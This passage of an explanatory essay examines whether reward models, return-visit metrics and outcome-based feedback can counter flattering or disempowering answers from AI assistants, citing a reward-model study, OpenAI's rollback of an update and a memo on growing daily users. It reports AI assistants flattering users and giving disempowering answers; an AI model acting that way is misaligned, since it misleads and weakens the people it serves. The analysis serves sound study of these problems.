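*Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. This result is better than user ratings would suggest, but it means that developers can't rely on such a reward model to counteract those ratings. The model that graded the answers for disempowerment was inconsistent, so the test could have missed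 a small effect.

Longer-term signals help only if they measure the right thing. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says OpenAI cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do than about time spent, but that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Tracking return visits would not have stopped the April update, which did well on that measure. In research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes, though heavy use may be a result of their difficulties rather than the cause.

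Return visits are also an awkward safeguard because companies are under commercial pressure to increase them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less flattering model, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Signals about results are more promising. Whether an edit stays in a program, or how a user judges advice after acting on it, is information that didn't exist when the assistant answered. Kongsilp's year-long run stayed stable when the model learned from true outcomes. However, the customer-service runs show that even correct feedback can narrow a model's skills if most of it concerns one kind of task. Jackson and colleagues expect coding assistants to take on longer jobs, after which users will judge the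 finished work instead of each edit. Those judgements should be more informative, but there will be fewer of them.
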